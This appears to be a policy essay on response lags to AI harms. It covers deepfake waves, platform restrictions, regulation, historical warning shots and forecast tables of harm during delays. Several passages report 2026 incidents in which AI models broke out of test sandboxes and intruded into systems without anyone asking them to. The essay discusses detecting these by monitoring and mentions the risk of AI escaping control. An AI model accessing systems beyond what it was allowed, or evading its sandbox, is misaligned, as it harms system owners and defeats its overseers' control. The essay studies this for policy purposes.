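Abraham and colleagues offer an institutional explanation. A few companies run self-driving cars under government permits, while thousands of anonymous users have copies of deepfake software that nobody can recall. They found that TikTok's August 2020 policy coincided with a large drop in the deepfake signal, but broad measures such as the EU's AI Act had no effect or coincided with an increase.

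The pattern fits DeepNude, whose developer withdrew it in a day while copies kept circulating. The data behind the pattern are weak, however. Abraham and colleagues checked the database against California's mandatory collision reports and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.12). A return to normal in press reports is therefore poor evidence that the roads became safer. For deepfakes, they had no official record for comparison and estimated the spread of the tools from how many users had bookmarked them on GitHub.

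### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology that develops faster than the rules meant to govern it, according to ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under no rules.

Politicians can use the pacing problem to argue against new laws as well as for them. At a House hearing on December 2, 2026, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked what good a rule would do if it took two to three years to develop and the technology "will probably look entirely different by the time it goes into effect." *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Burlison first wanted to know where existing laws fall short. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit,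 told the same hearing that the break-ins traced back to the people who designed the sandboxes and supervised the tests, and that the law can already require them to take reasonable care.

Some of the platform cases support Chilson. The FCC took 18 days to apply a 1991 law to cloned voices, and Ofcom opened its case on X 15 days after the Grok wave began. Both could act this quickly because they had broad laws, and a law that defines a harm without specifying the technology can stay useful for decades.

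The law on computer break-ins has a gap that the law on robocalls did not. Johnson explains that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorized access a crime only if someone intended it, and that in many of the 2026 cases no person had asked the model to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable. Until Congress does so, prosecutors may not have the fast route that worked for cloned voices.

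### Adapting before a capability spreads

If law is slow, another option is to use the time before a dangerous capability becomes common. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. Her argument depends on the cost of training the best model rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

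A government that wants to keep a fixed capability, such as help with attacking a power grid, away from terrorists would therefore have to watch more people and computers every year. Toner is arguing against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build in safeguards, with no end date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, where nonproliferation was costly but at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

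Toner would use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She would lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying open release of new capabilities, and by forecasting them earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Mythos model only to selected organizations fits the first method.

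Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They note that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. On their account, a capability is developed, spreads, causes a first injury and then has wider effects, and a society can intervene at the later stages even if it has lost control of the earlier ones.

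Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, for instance if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models better at hacking. She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she is much less confident that adaptation would help.

Defenders also take time to respond. Two senators warned in a November 2026 letter that testing and installing software fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months, even when the fixes exist (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A buffer of a few months could run out before a hospital had finished patching.

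The platform lags give a rough idea of which responses would fit within Toner's buffer of a couple of years. All 11 dated first restrictions came within a year of onset, so most would fit. Only 3 of the 13 pooled cases showed any evidence of working enforcement. Minnesota's ban, now on hold, was the only American legal duty to take effect in under two years without relying on a law already passed for an earlier wave.

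### Whether a warning shot speeds policy

Many people who worry about extreme AI risks expect a smaller disaster, a "warning shot," to bring action. The newsletter The Option Space tested this idea against history by looking at when such events led to international agreements. The table uses its dates.

| Event | Response | Time from event |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | US industry creates a safety institute, no treaty | 9 months |
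| Chernobyl reactor explosion, April 1986 | Two binding conventions | 5 months |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 years |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Revised international health rules, 2005 | 2 years |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | – |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2020 | Pandemic agreement, 2025 | 5 years |

The size of the disaster does not explain these differences. Fukushima got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced no treaty, and COVID-19 led to an agreement without direct enforcement powers or American participation. The Option Space attributes the speed after Chernobyl to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included both Cold War blocs and could draft a treaty quickly. Fallout had also crossed borders and clearly came from one reactor.

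The ozone treaty came quickly after the discovery of the hole, but scientists had proposed the mechanism in 1974, and the chemical industry held off regulation for a decade. By 1985, the United Nations had a negotiating framework and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a ready solution and favorable politics coincide. The Option Space uses well-documented cases that people already cite in debates about AI, so the table cannot show how often disasters lead to treaties.

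Skeptics doubt that AI will provide such a moment. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight criteria for an effective warning. The event must be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a policy must be ready. People would probably not agree to blame AI for an engineered pandemic, since the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. An attack on a power grid could be seen as just another cyberattack, or could persuade governments to buy more AI for defense. The writers favor an immediate halt to frontier development, so they have a reason to argue against waiting, but their criteria can be checked case by case.

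Other skeptics focus on how people interpret events. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, calls the idea that a disaster will bring easy support a fantasy and writes that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone." A comment on a copy of Elmore's essay cites the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation," because people can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor bug. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that even a large and fairly unambiguous scare could get a minimal response or one that backfires. A more hopeful essay, *Preparing for a warning shot*, argues that preparation is worth the effort because the reaction could be good or bad.

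The 2026 break-ins are an early test. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators of both parties were negotiating a safety bill. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, their main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, so that protest may have influenced them more than the hacks did.

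President Trump kept to a hands-off policy on AI that month, citing competition with China (Johnson (2026), *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). At the December hearing, some members still thought current law might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Democrats promised investigations starting in January.

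So far the break-ins have sped up proposals and inquiries but have not led to a federal duty. By the skeptics' criteria they were a weak warning, since AI was clearly responsible but few members of the public felt any effect. The platform cases support the view that preparation matters more than shock. Regulators acted within weeks where a law was already in force. The Swift deepfakes shocked far more people, but the American removal duty came 28 months later.

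### Harm during the lag

The harm from a slow response depends on how fast the abuse grows as well as on how long the response takes. Let h₀ be the harm per day when the wave begins, g its daily growth rate and L the lag in days. The harm on day t is h₀e^(gt), and adding this up from day 0 to day L gives

H(L) = h₀(e^(gL) − 1)/g

If there is no growth, this reduces to h₀ × L, so doubling the lag doubles the harm. With growth, each extra day of lag adds more harm than the day before.

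The growth rate of a future harm is unknown, but the growth of AI capability is one possible stand-in. The evaluation group METR measures capability by "time horizon," the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The number of doublings during a lag is the lag divided by this doubling time.

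The first two lags in the table are measured from release. X blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing 21 days after launching the editing feature, and Amazon published its disclosure rule 280 days after ChatGPT's release. The last two columns show figures for a hypothetical harm that starts at 10 incidents a day.

| Lag | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Incidents without growth | Incidents if the rate doubles every 3.6 months |
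|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0.2 | 1.1 times | 210 | 225 |
| 280 days | 2.6 | 5.9 times | 2,800 | 7,700 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 3,650 | 14,300 |

Growth hardly affects the total number of incidents if platforms respond within three weeks. If the response takes a year, growth almost quadruples the total, and more than half of the incidents occur in the last 3.6 months. Finishing that response 3.6 months sooner would therefore prevent most of the harm.

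Burlison's two to three years would span 7 to 10 doublings, multiplying time horizons by roughly 100 to 1,000. The estimated median lag for an American legal duty, 8 years and 5 months, would span 28 doublings and multiply them by more than 200 million. That last figure is implausible, so the trend can be extended over a company's response time but not over a legislature's.

### What the doubling time leaves out

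The doubling time is the best-supported part of METR's finding. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The amount of progress needed to double an AI time horizon also varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

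METR's time horizon measure mostly covers software tasks, and models do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' performance in real work may also lag behind their test results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

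The larger problem for a forecast of harm is that capability is only one cause of harm. The number of Grok images grew 14-fold from one nine-day period to the next around New Year 2026, mainly because more people joined in. A capable model can also cause little harm for years if few people want to misuse it or if defenders improve at the same pace. A harm rate that doubles every 3.6 months is therefore only an illustration, and the true rate for a new abuse could be far higher or close to zero.

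### When the first event cannot be undone

The formula for H(L) fits harm that arrives in many small pieces, because a company that acts on day 21 prevents everything that would have happened from day 22. If the danger is instead a single event, such as the release of an engineered virus, the harm is zero until the event and may be close to its full size soon afterwards. A lag counted from onset then measures only how quickly people react after the disaster. The virus would also keep spreading after the company that supplied the model had shut the model down.

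What matters is the chance that the event happens before protection is in place. If that chance starts at a rate λ₀ per month and grows at rate g, the probability of at least one event within L months is

P(L) = 1 − e^(−λ₀(e^(gL) − 1)/g)

If an event had a constant 0.1% risk of happening each month, to use an invented figure, the chance of it happening within a year would be 1.2%. If the risk started at 0.1% a month and doubled every 3.6 months, the chance would be 4.6%. L has to be measured from when the event first becomes possible, and nobody may know when that was. For a harm that has never happened, there are also no past events from which to estimate λ₀.

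The essay *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that people may pass a point of no return without realizing it, so a useful warning has to come before that point. Platforms did not face this problem with generative AI abuse, since Reddit, Amazon and Google all responded late and could still reduce the abuse that remained.

### Forecasts by type of harm

The forecast should depend on whether one company can stop the harm, whether outsiders can see it, and whether anyone can undo it. The first table covers reversible harms and measures response times from the first documented incident, or from the first break-in if the harm was hidden. Its ranges are judgments and should contain roughly three in four new cases. The firmest range is for the time to a first restriction on visible abuse that one company can stop on its own service. That took between 3 days and 10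 months in seven of nine past cases.

| Reversible harm | Acknowledgement | First restriction | Written rule | Working enforcement | New legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One control point, visible | Within a month | 3 days–10 months | 0–10 months | 2 weeks to over 3 years | 7 months–8 years |
| One control point, hidden | 10 days–8 months | 1 week–7 months | 2–12 months | 6 months to over 3 years | 2–6 years |
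| Many control points, visible | Within 2 months | 1 day–2 months for the first company, over 6 years for the last | 2 months–2 years | Over 5 years | 2–9 years |
| Many control points, hidden | 3 months–2 years | 3 months–3 years | 6 months–4 years | Over 5 years, perhaps never | 3–10 years |

If a law already in force covers the harm, the legal step takes no time and the remaining delay is in enforcement. The row for hidden harms with one control point rests mainly on the 2026 break-ins, which are not independent cases. The last row, which draws on cloned-voice fraud and the FTC's unfinished ban on impersonating individuals, has the least support.

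Within the first row, the company's financial stake is the best guide to which end of the range to expect. A company that can restrict a feature without losing much revenue will probably do so within two weeks, though the Amazon case is a reason not to rely on this. If companies impose restrictions within two weeks in all of the next five waves of this kind, including at least two where the company earned money from the abuse, the upper end of the range should drop to about three months.

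For hidden harms, the number to watch is how long discovery takes, and it took Anthropic months. If a developer's live monitoring caught the next break-in within a day, and an outside body confirmed the date, the forecast range for the time to a first restriction should shrink to days. If another break-in surfaced only after six months, that would show the new testing rules had not solved the problem.

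Repeating the app-store tests would help check the forecast for cases with many control points. If researchers found almost no nudification apps in either store throughout 2027, a five-year forecast would be too pessimistic for enforcement at the stores, although copies would remain on users' own computers.

For an irreversible harm, response time should be counted from before the first full event, because the aim is to prevent that event. The ranges below start at the first sign of danger, such as a worrying test result or a small incident, whether or not anyone notices it. They are less certain than the ranges above, and perhaps half of new cases will fall outside them.

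| Irreversible harm | First restriction | Written rule | Working enforcement | New legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One control point, visible signs | Same day–2 months | 1–6 months | 6 months–3 years | 2–6 years |
| One control point, hidden signs | 2–8 months | 4–12 months | 1–4 years | 2–8 years |
| Many control points, visible signs | Same day–2 months, at the first developer only | 1–12 months | None that lasts | 2–8 years |
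| Many control points, hidden signs | No basis for a range | No basis for a range | No basis for a range | No basis for a range |

The short times in the first row come from cases such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. Outsiders hear about such decisions mainly when a company discloses them or a newspaper finds out. They rarely hear about worrying results that a company overrode, so the true range is probably longer. An independent evaluator with access to internal records could test this by publishing the dates of worrying results and of the decisions that followed.

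If an adaptation buffer lasts a year, a restriction by the first developer and a written rule would probably be in place in time, working enforcement might not be, and a new law almost certainly would not be. Where many developers can supply the capability, the first developer's restriction works only until somebody publishes a comparable model. This forecast therefore depends most on how soon an openly published model matches a restricted one. Three months would leave time for little besides emergency patching, while two years would be enough for most of Toner's list.

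The legal forecast has the clearest test. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act by June 2027, most of its measures would apply after an 18-month delay, by December 2028. That is about 29 months after OpenAI's disclosure, near the short end of the range. If no comparable bill has passed by the end of 2027, the same delay would push the earliest date to mid-2029, three years after the break-in, and the forecast's lower limit of two years should rise accordingly.
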